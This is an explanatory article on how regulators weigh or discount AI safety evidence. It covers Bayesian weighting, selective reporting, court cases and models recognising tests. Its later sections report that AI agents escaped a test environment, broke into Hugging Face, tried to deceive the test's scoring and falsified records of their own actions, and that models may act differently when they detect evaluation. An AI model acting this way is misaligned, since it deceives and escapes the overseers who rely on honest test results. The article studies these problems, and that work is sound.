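# Discounting of safety evidence in regulatory decisions about AI systems

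## Safety evidence and the bodies that decide on AI systems

A regulator deciding whether an AI system may go on sale, stay in use or return after a suspension usually has technical findings about the system's safety. It also has forecasts of economic benefit, advice on national security, instructions from ministers and some opinion of the company. Discounting means giving a safety finding less weight than its reliability and relevance warrant. It can happen as easily to a finding that a system is safe as to a finding that it is dangerous. To an outsider, discounting looks much like ordinary judgement, because an official may accept a finding in full and still decide that something else matters more.

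Safety evidence here means test results, incident data and expert analysis that bear on how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how much harm it could cause. A safety finding is a single result drawn from that evidence. The deciding body is the office with legal power to approve, restrict, suspend or reinstate a system. The testing body produces the evidence. It may be a government office, an outside group or, very often, the company that built the system.

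### Kinds of safety evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with scored answers). Scale AI made it with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), which tests advanced models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. A high score on such a test is fairly strong evidence that a model has the knowledge, but it does not show whether anyone would use that knowledge to do harm or whether the model's safeguards would let them. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have missed the prompts and tools that would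 have brought it out.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, for instance by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, red-teams models from several companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT 5.6, and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. Reproducing a vulnerability proves that it exists, but failing to find one proves much less, because the result depends on how long the testers had, how skilled they were and how much of the system they could see.

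Incident reports record harm or near misses outside a test. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an incident proves that a break-in can happen but gives little evidence of how often, because nobody keeps a matching count of the uneventful runs, and because a report exists only if the company notices the problem and discloses it. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

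Field trials test a system under real conditions, usually with limits and supervision. The British government ran two pilots in which advanced models looked for weaknesses in its own computer systems, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits them with helping to identify and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. A trial shows how a system performs with real data and staff, which a benchmark cannot. But a count of successes is of limited use without an error rate, and most pilots are too small to detect a harm that occurs once in a million uses.

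In an expert review, specialists judge what all the other evidence shows. On 29 November 2026 AISI sent the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter about the pace of AI development, and he read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI concluded that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but said it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Expert review can address questions that no test yet covers, including questions about the future. But it adds no new measurements, and an official who would rather not act can always cite the stated uncertainty.

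### The decisions

Approval is the strictest of the arrangements. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US already regulates aircraft and medicines this way. The rule for medicines followed a disaster in 1937, when the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The company's control laboratory had cleared it after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. More than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by making firms submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

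A licence permits an activity or an organisation, while an approval typically covers a product. The Great American AI Act, a draft US bill, would have CAISI license independent organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but, as Transformer points out, would not have to follow its recommendations.

An exemption takes a product or class of products outside a rule, while a waiver releases a particular applicant from a rule that remains in force, normally for a limited time and on conditions. Statutes use the two words inconsistently. In either case, a system operates without meeting the ordinary requirement, so the safety evidence has to provide the assurance that the requirement would otherwise have provided.

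Suspension withdraws permission or access, often quickly and on incomplete evidence, and reinstatement restores it. In 2026 the US government suspended access to Mythos and Fable by imposing export controls on them.

The type of decision determines who loses when the evidence is thin. An applicant for approval has to show that the product is safe, so a gap in the evidence keeps it off the market. A system facing suspension is already in use, and a gap tends to keep it there unless the law lets officials act on suspicion. Procedural details can shift the burden of proof without anyone saying so. The 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, so delay favoured the seller. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, when it also introduced a requirement for clinical trials.

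### What else reaches the deciding body

Economic benefit is the easiest of the other inputs to quantify. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, uses OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee translates this into up to £38 billion of extra output a year, and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These figures cover AI as a whole, so they are little help to an official who has to estimate what the country would lose if one model were released three months late.

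Access to a service is a narrower consideration, but often a more pressing one. The British government wants to extend its cyber-defence pilots across the public sector, and a regulator that held back the models would also hold back the defence. National security can be a reason both for and against restriction in the same decision. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for attack methods and biological weapons, while the White House wants the United States to keep its lead in the technology.

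The law also limits what regulators can do. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the committee notes that those companies are outside British jurisdiction. Political direction limits officials too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. A federal office that wanted compulsory tests would have had to argue against his approach. The company's standing also matters, because a regulator may accept assurances more readily from a developer it trusts and less readily from one it dislikes.

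None of this is improper in itself. The Commons committee holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. A testing body can estimate how likely a harm is, but it has no special authority on how much harm is worth accepting for a given benefit.

### Who tests and who decides

In the United States testing and deciding belong to different offices. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies, on an annual allocation of $10 million. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer, which describes its part in the 2026 decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT 5.6 as peripheral. The decision to block the two Anthropic models formally came from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, and people around the president did much to shape it. (Whether CAISI is independent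 enough of the White House is a separate dispute.)

Newer American tests of AI models' hacking ability follow the same pattern. They stem from an executive order of 2 June 2026, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stresses that the government can only invite companies to take part. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, writes that when the White House announced that the framework was complete, an official gave no immediate details of how the government would report results or which metrics it would use. In car safety, by contrast, a single federal agency crashes the cars, analyses and shares the data, and sets the national standards.

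The European Union has given both roles to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models (those that can serve many different uses). Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The staff is small for the job, with 36 people in the evaluation unit when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

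The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover particular uses rather than the underlying models, will apply later. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. National authorities will handle much of that enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact.

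Britain has a strong body for testing AI models but no real body for deciding whether they can be released. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said it wanted existing regulators to oversee most AI according to where people use it, so a medical regulator would deal with a medical use. AISI builds the evidence that informs government decisions. It has tested more than 30 models, and its budget is about eight times CAISI's. But it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and it depends on the goodwill of developers. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the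 institute. The Commons committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to require access and the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

In October 2026, ministers proposed additions to a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets one new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October more modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats. The bill was still not law on 30 November, when Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

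There is a reasonable case for separating technical evaluation from regulation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes that AISI should be independent and technical, and should not become a regulator. Companies may well give scientists more access to their systems if those scientists cannot fine them. The drawback is that the scientists must then pass their findings to decision-makers who may not understand them and who, in the United States and Britain, have no general duty to respond.

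### Why the weighing is hard

Any regulator of a complicated product has to judge tests it did not design. Aviation officials can check theirs against a long record. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and its tests are new. The same proposal says the main obstacles to an approval scheme include the difficulty of writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each one. AISI has told the British government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). So even a sound finding that today's safeguards work may not apply to the next model.

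The product also changes after the decision. An aircraft certificate covers a fixed design, whereas a developer can retrain a model, adjust its safeguards or connect it to new tools while people are using it. AISI's findings on Mythos concern the version it examined. Someone has to judge, without a new test, how much they reveal about Mythos 5.1.

Much of the safety evidence about AI systems comes from their developers. Developers have the fullest access to their systems and usually know them best, but they also want to sell them, so regulators have some reason for caution. Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem, because they need the developer's cooperation to get access and sometimes its consent to publish. At the hearing on 30 November, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted a lot of the evidence an evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

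## What it means to discount a safety finding

A regulator can treat a developer's own tests with caution without discounting them. Telling the difference requires a benchmark for how far a finding should change the regulator's mind. The usual benchmark is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule with a weight

The rule is simplest when written in odds:

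posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the system has a serious flaw divided by the chance that it has none, as judged before the finding. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the finding. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the system has a serious flaw than if it has none.

Suppose a health regulator has to decide whether a hospital may keep using a triage chatbot, a program that questions patients to determine who should see a doctor first. Based on similar products, officials estimate a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw. An outside laboratory then runs a test that 90% of flawed systems fail, along with 10% of sound ones. The chatbot fails. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 9 gives even odds, or a 50% chance of a flaw. The chance is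 only 50%, even though the test is right nine times in ten, because among 100 such chatbots, 10 are flawed and 9 of those fail, while 90 are sound and 9 of those also fail.

Discounting adds one term, a weight w between 0 and 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

At w = 1 this is Bayes' rule. At w = 0.5 the likelihood ratio shrinks to its square root, 3, and the chance of a flaw rises only to 25%. At w = 0 it stays at 10%, as if the laboratory had never run the test. If the regulator suspends any system whose chance of a flaw exceeds 30%, then of these three weights only full weight leads to suspension. (The break-even point is a weight of about 0.61.)

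Discounting a finding means acting on a w below 1 when the likelihood ratio already reflects how reliable and relevant the finding is. A finding from a poor test has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so officials who barely react to it may be giving it full weight.

The formula comes from experimental economics. Grether's 1980 paper *Bayes rule as a descriptive model* tested some psychologists' claim that people ignore prior information when they revise their beliefs, and confirmed it for subjects who were inexperienced or had no money at stake. In the general form that grew out of this work, the prior odds can have their own exponent. Neglecting the prior is a different mistake from discounting, and in the chatbot case it has the opposite effect. An official who forgot that most such products are sound, and started from even odds, would put the chance of a flaw at 90%.

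*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) uses the version with a single weight, written in logarithms so that w multiplies the log of the likelihood ratio. The 500 subjects, who guessed which of two decks a card came from, gave weak signals a weight above 1 and strong signals a weight below 1. On the fitted curve, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 9 gets a weight of about 0.73, which would raise the regulator's estimate from 10% to a little over 35%, still enough for suspension.

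The formula also applies to good news. Suppose patient complaints had led the regulator to suspend the chatbot and put the chance of a flaw at 60%, and the chatbot then passed the laboratory's test. Sound systems pass nine times as often as flawed ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1/9. At full weight, the chance of a flaw falls to 14% and the chatbot can return, but at half weight it falls only to 33% and the chatbot stays suspended. Patients may then wait longer for a doctor, though probably nobody will trace the delay to an official's discounting of the test result.

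Officials can discount findings about how much harm a system could do, as well as findings about whether it has a flaw. An official makes this mistake if they accept that the chatbot has a flaw and read good evidence that the flaw could kill people, but plan only for inconvenience.

### Decisions that resemble discounting

The 30% threshold is a judgement about values. A regulator should suspend a chatbot when the chance that it is flawed, multiplied by the harm of leaving a flawed chatbot in use, exceeds the chance that it is sound, multiplied by the harm of withdrawing a sound one. A 30% threshold therefore implies that leaving a flawed chatbot in use is about 2.3 times as bad as withdrawing a sound one.

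*Outweighing* changes that threshold but not the belief. Suppose the hospital has no doctor on duty at night, so nobody would sort the patients without the chatbot. Officials accept the laboratory's finding, agree that the chance of a flaw is 50%, and set the threshold at 60%. The chatbot stays, just as it would have if they had given the finding half weight. But they are now committed to the view that withdrawing a sound chatbot would be one and a half times as bad as keeping a flawed one, which other people can dispute.

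Elections can legitimately change thresholds. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) quotes Justice William Rehnquist's opinion in a 1983 car safety case, which called a change of administration a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits. Rehnquist added that an agency may also assess the administrative record in light of the administration's philosophy. That is harder to reconcile with the distinction between thresholds and evidence, since a philosophy can determine how much a harm matters but doesn't affect how often flawed chatbots fail a test.

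*Exclusion* happens when the rules bar officials from considering a finding. If the law told the health regulator to consider only whether the chatbot protects patients' data, officials might believe the laboratory's finding and still have to ignore it. Objections to that restriction should go to the legislature. American law can require exclusion. In the same 1983 case, usually known as *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a rule is normally invalid if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

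*Suppression* means withholding the finding from the people who decide. If the hospital's managers lock the laboratory's report in a drawer, the officials stay at 10%, and they have correctly weighed all the evidence they had. Suppression is probably worse than discounting, but the managers committed it, and better reasoning by the officials would not have helped.

An official can also avoid an awkward finding by *never asking for the evidence*. If nobody commissions the laboratory test, a 10% estimate is perfectly proper, but the decision not to test is at fault. A chatbot with a 10% chance of a flaw has an 18% chance of failing the test, and a failure would have changed the outcome. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence can lead to the systematic neglect of some risks, and that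 regulators should begin by making it easier to identify and study them. A high standard is a high threshold and does not by itself involve discounting, but combined with a failure to look, it can have much the same effect. If the regulator would suspend the chatbot only at a 95% probability of a flaw, the chatbot would have to fail three independent tests of this quality, and somebody would have to order all three.

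*Rebuttal on the merits* lowers the likelihood ratio for a stated reason. Suppose officials learn from the laboratory's transcripts that the testers used a version of the chatbot that the hospital has since replaced, and that most of the relevant code has been rewritten. A failure by the old version is weak evidence about the new one, so officials who stay near 10% have given the finding its proper weight.

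*State Farm* shows that an agency can rebut some safety evidence and neglect other evidence in the same decision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, reasoning that drivers would detach the belts. In surveys of cars that already had automatic belts, belt use was more than double the rate for manual belts. The agency answered that those cars also had interlocks to deter drivers from detaching the belts, and that their buyers were not typical. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the agency could judge whether the surveys applied to drivers in general. But the justices found that it had apparently not considered inertia, which its own studies had found significant. Inertia matters because an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until somebody detaches it again. The agency had also never considered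 requiring airbags alone, although it still thought they were effective.

Defenders of the decision to drop the rule argued that "substantial uncertainty" about its benefits was enough to justify it. The Court agreed that serious uncertainty can justify dropping a safety standard if the record supports it and the agency explains it, but held that merely reciting the phrase is insufficient. In Bayesian terms, uncertainty about a test belongs in the likelihood ratio, and an official who puts it there has to say what the uncertainty is and how much difference it makes. An official who cites uncertainty only in general terms can discount any finding completely.

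Officials often dispute part of a finding and decide that other considerations outweigh the rest. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) reviewed the Commerce Secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. The Census Bureau, the expert body, predicted that the question would cut response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%. The Secretary replied that the surveys behind the prediction were long, with more than 45 questions on a range of topics, and that these households might have had other reasons not to respond. He then decided that fuller citizenship data was worth whatever risk remained. The majority found this reasonable and said the choice called for "value-laden decisionmaking".

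### Four checks

If the triage chatbot stays in use after failing its test, an outsider cannot tell from that alone how much weight officials gave the finding. They may have given it half weight. They may also have given it full weight but started from a 4% chance of a flaw, which would raise their estimate to 27%, or they may have had a threshold of 60%. Regulators rarely publish their starting estimate or their threshold. Four checks can provide indirect evidence of the weight, but each can mislead.

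Documents can show whether a safety finding reached decision-makers, when it did, and whether they received it in full or as a line in a summary. A finding that never arrived suggests suppression or a poor channel of communication. American rulemaking is one of the easiest places to check, because agencies post the public's comments in open files called dockets, while a private briefing to a minister leaves no such record. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments from 40 dockets related to AI and traced the sources they cited. They found that, for comments of the same length, businesses supplied agencies with less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources.

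The fact that a regulator received a safety finding shows little about whether it used the finding. Feldman et al. observe that organisations in general systematically gather more information than they use and continue to ask for more, partly because gathering it has symbolic value. A regulator may likewise commission a test for the symbolic value of having done so.

An official who disagrees with a safety finding should be able to say why. American agencies have a legal duty to do this when they make rules. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, describes it as a familiar principle that an agency must respond to significant comments. However, Pierce doubts that the wider requirement to give reasons applies to the President, who has taken most of the important actions of his second administration himself.

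Regulators can also answer a finding only as a formality. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. That may well be true, but the figure doesn't measure how many comments the agencies discounted, since some must have been wrong, or right about something that called for no change. Silence doesn't prove that a finding was discounted either, because an official may weigh it properly in an emergency and have no time to write down the reasoning.

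Checking whether the opposite finding would have changed the decision comes closest to measuring how much weight the finding received. Suppose the regulator's threshold for acting is a 30% chance of a flaw. At full weight, a failed test puts the chatbot's chance of a flaw at 50% and a passed test puts it at about 1%, so the result determines the decision. At half weight, the figures are 25% and about 4%. Both are below the threshold, so the decision is the same whether the chatbot passes or fails.

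But the check gives false alarms. With a threshold of 60%, the chatbot stays in use after either result even if officials give the finding full weight. An official who has good reasons to be nearly certain beforehand will also make the same decision either way. Nobody observes the decision that would have followed the opposite finding, so the evidence has to come from drafts, timing and what officials said before the finding.

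In the census case, the Secretary had answered the Bureau's finding to the majority's satisfaction. Yet the Court concluded that his official reason for adding the question, a Justice Department request for data to help enforce voting rights, did not adequately explain the decision. According to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a summary of the ruling, he took steps to reinstate the question a week into his tenure, and his staff tried to elicit requests from other agencies before turning to the voting-rights rationale. The Court called the explanation "more of a distraction". It did not rule on what he would have done with a different forecast, but the sequence of events suggests that a somewhat worse one would not have stopped him. This is not proof, because people sometimes drop a favourite plan when the news is bad enough. A regulator can make the check much easier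 to apply by writing down, before a test, which result will lead to which decision.

An outsider who cannot see how much weight a regulator gave the evidence in one decision can sometimes tell, by comparing two decisions, that it weighed similar evidence differently. Suppose a health regulator clears one company's chatbot on the strength of a trial with 200 patients, then dismisses a trial of the same size that found a rival's chatbot dangerous because 200 patients are too few. The regulator should explain why it treated the two trials differently. American courts apply a related principle to agencies over time. According to Pierce, an agency that changes direction has to acknowledge the change and explain it adequately.

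Comparing decisions in similar cases can mislead, because cases that look alike may differ in important ways. Two hundred patients without a death are weak evidence that a chatbot never kills anyone, while two deaths among 200 that doctors trace to its advice are strong evidence that it can. The trials are the same size, but their results have very different likelihood ratios. Thresholds can also differ for good reasons, for instance if one hospital has a night doctor and another has none. Regulators of new technology have few past decisions to compare. The comparison also cannot detect an official who gives every finding half its proper weight, because that official treats similar cases alike.

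### Whether a right weight exists

This account assumes that a finding has a correct weight, which a sceptic can deny. The likelihood ratio of 9 came from known failure rates. For a new kind of AI system, nobody has a set of flawed and sound examples from which to measure such rates, so the ratio is a judgement. On this view, an outsider who accuses a regulator of discounting a finding is only saying that they would have judged it differently.

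The majority in the census case took a similar position. Justice Breyer, who disagreed, thought the Secretary should have either deferred to the Bureau or specially justified drawing his own inferences. The majority objected that this treated the Bureau's predictions as the standard of reasonableness, when they were simply evidence for the Secretary to consider. The objection had some merit. The Bureau was pessimistic about response rates but confident that it could build a model that accurately estimated the citizenship of 35 million people, although the model did not exist when the Secretary had to decide. Experts can overrate their own findings, so the weight they would give a finding is not a neutral standard.

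The sceptic is right that nobody can show that an official used a weight of 0.6 when the correct figure was 1. However, the decision often does not depend on such an exact figure. With a starting estimate of 10%, any likelihood ratio above about 3.9 raises the estimate past the 30% threshold for suspension. Informed people who put the ratio anywhere between 4 and 20 would therefore agree on suspension, even though they disagree considerably about the strength of the test. If officials still leave the chatbot in use, something else must explain their decision, such as a lower starting estimate, a higher threshold or a specific fault in the test.

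Another way to test reasoning is to check whether it is consistent, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Grether (1992), in *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic*, gave people problems about the contents of bingo cages and found that they seemed to use different strategies for mathematically equivalent problems, depending on the data they saw. One can call this inconsistency an error without saying which strategy was better.

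Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They measure movement in a person's stated probability p as the sum of its squared changes, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence. In the chatbot example, averaged over passes and failures, both are about 0.035 at full weight. At half weight, the average movement is 0.007, while uncertainty falls by 0.028. If an official halved every finding, this gap would show up over many chatbots in the stated probabilities alone, so nobody would need to agree on the likelihood ratio of any test. The method could therefore detect an official who discounts everything equally, which a comparison of like cases would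 miss.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have. The test is harder to apply to regulators, who mostly announce decisions rather than repeatedly stating their beliefs as numbers, as the forecasters did. It is also weakest at detecting the most stubborn kind of discounting, because a single series of very small changes can never show that someone reasoned badly. An official whose estimate stayed close to 10% throughout may have ignored every finding, or may have received only weak ones.

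## When a safety finding deserves less weight

An official who barely reacts to a safety finding may have a good reason. The finding may come from a test that the developer repeated until it got the result it wanted, or from a model that could tell it was being tested. Such faults bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the official may still be giving the finding all the weight it deserves. But few faults make a finding completely uninformative, and some weaken evidence that a system is safe much more than evidence that it is dangerous.

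### Selective reporting

Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. A safe model is then three times as likely to pass, so a regulator who had put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% should lower it to 25% after a pass.

The developer might instead run the test five times and report only the best result. A safe model fails all five independent tries with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so its developer can almost always report a pass. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so its developer can report a pass 83% of the time. The pass now favours safety by only 1.2 to 1, and the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe should fall only from 50% to 45%.

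The hidden results may matter far more than the published one. This developer would report "passed" whether the model passed four times in five or only once. A safe model is more than 11 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass four times, but an unsafe model is about 800 times as likely as a safe one to pass only once. If the developer reported a failure, however, the regulator should take it very seriously, because an unsafe model is almost 17,000 times as likely as a safe one to fail all five times.

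In practice, tries are seldom independent. If a model gives the same answers every time, four more attempts don't help it, and the ratio stays at 3 to 1. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates the effect for public rankings of models. In its illustrative scenarios, a company that secretly tries 27 related versions must meet the same statistical threshold as one that tries 5 to 19 independent versions, depending on how alike the related versions are.

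The number 27 comes from a real case. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing its Llama 4 models. An unstated policy let a few companies do this and publish only their best score. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so the case is only indirect evidence about safety testing, but it shows that large developers select which results to publish when the rules allow it.

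Developers also have legitimate reasons to repeat a test. The equipment may have failed, or engineers may have found a flaw, repaired it and tested the repaired model, in which case the later pass is a new finding about a different system. A regulator usually doesn't know whether there were undisclosed runs. If an official thinks there is an even chance that the developer picked the best of five runs, they should treat a pass as favouring safety by about 1.7 to 1, which still lowers a 50% estimate that the system is unsafe to 37%. The possibility of selection therefore doesn't justify ignoring the result. The official can also ask how many times the developer ran the test, and has little excuse for raising the suspicion without asking.

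Selection can start before anyone runs a test. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A safety file that lists no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety if nobody at the company was required to record them.

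### Models that recognise tests

A test result predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe model passes 30% of the time. If the unsafe model recognises the test half the time and then behaves as a safe model would, its pass rate rises to 60%. A pass then favours safety by only 1.5 to 1, down from 3 to 1, but a failure still favours danger by 4 to 1, down from 7 to 1. An official who cites test recognition as a reason to dismiss a failure therefore needs a further argument.

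Models can recognise tests to some extent. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 openly available models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Much of this was recognition of exam-like formatting. On prompts that varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.622 and several of the stronger models did no better than guessing. For models of this size, testers can therefore probably reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary conversations. This may not work for the strongest commercial models, which are considerably more capable.

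Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. The paper's review of earlier work also links models' spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

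A test that reads like fiction can make a model look more dangerous than it is, the opposite of the error that critics of testing fear. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If the models behaved well only under observation, they should have complied more when told the situation was real. Telling a model that the situation was hypothetical raised compliance in a few cases, by 30 percentage points for one mid-sized model.

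A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six open models and could separate test prompts from real ones in all six. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses did contain one. Perhaps the models usually don't mention the tests they recognise, or perhaps the detectors partly picked up something else, such as the style of the prompts. Either way, if a model doesn't mention testing, that is poor evidence that it took the test for real use.

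Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue a judgement on a leading model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticises the developer for treating the episode as a procedural footnote. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model can often distinguish tests from real use even when it doesn't say so.

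When an evaluator submits no report, the reason for its absence should lead a regulator to give less weight to reassuring results from similar tests of the same model. The reduction should vary from test to test, depending on how often the model recognises the particular test, which testers can try to measure. In the training environments that it monitored, Anthropic found genuine internal signs of test suspicion in only about 1 in 1,000 transcripts, often where a task was impossible or a conversation had become implausibly intense.

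### Tampering with scores and records

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. The agents (models working through long tasks on their own) also tried to interfere with the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the independent evaluator METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes large joint efforts by the agents to find out how the scoring worked and to deceive it. The agents also studied ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

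A test score is good evidence only if the system being tested could not influence it except by doing the task. If it could, an official could reasonably conclude that the results need confirmation from records the system cannot reach. That doubt would have been justified in the case described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to the report, most of the agents already had the correct answer through cheating, and the company's scoring program did not check how they had found it. The agents wrongly believed that it did, so their further efforts to get past that check did not improve their scores. Even so, a correct answer did not show that an agent had done the task as intended.

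Tampering is also evidence of danger, so an official who threw out the whole evaluation as contaminated would lose its most important finding. The investigators' figures deserve some caution because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. But an error in the 7% figure would not change the conclusion that some agents altered records. Anthropic, a competitor, raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

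### Tests that differ from real use

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the July tests did not reflect the settings of its products. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure, and found that its attack rate can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

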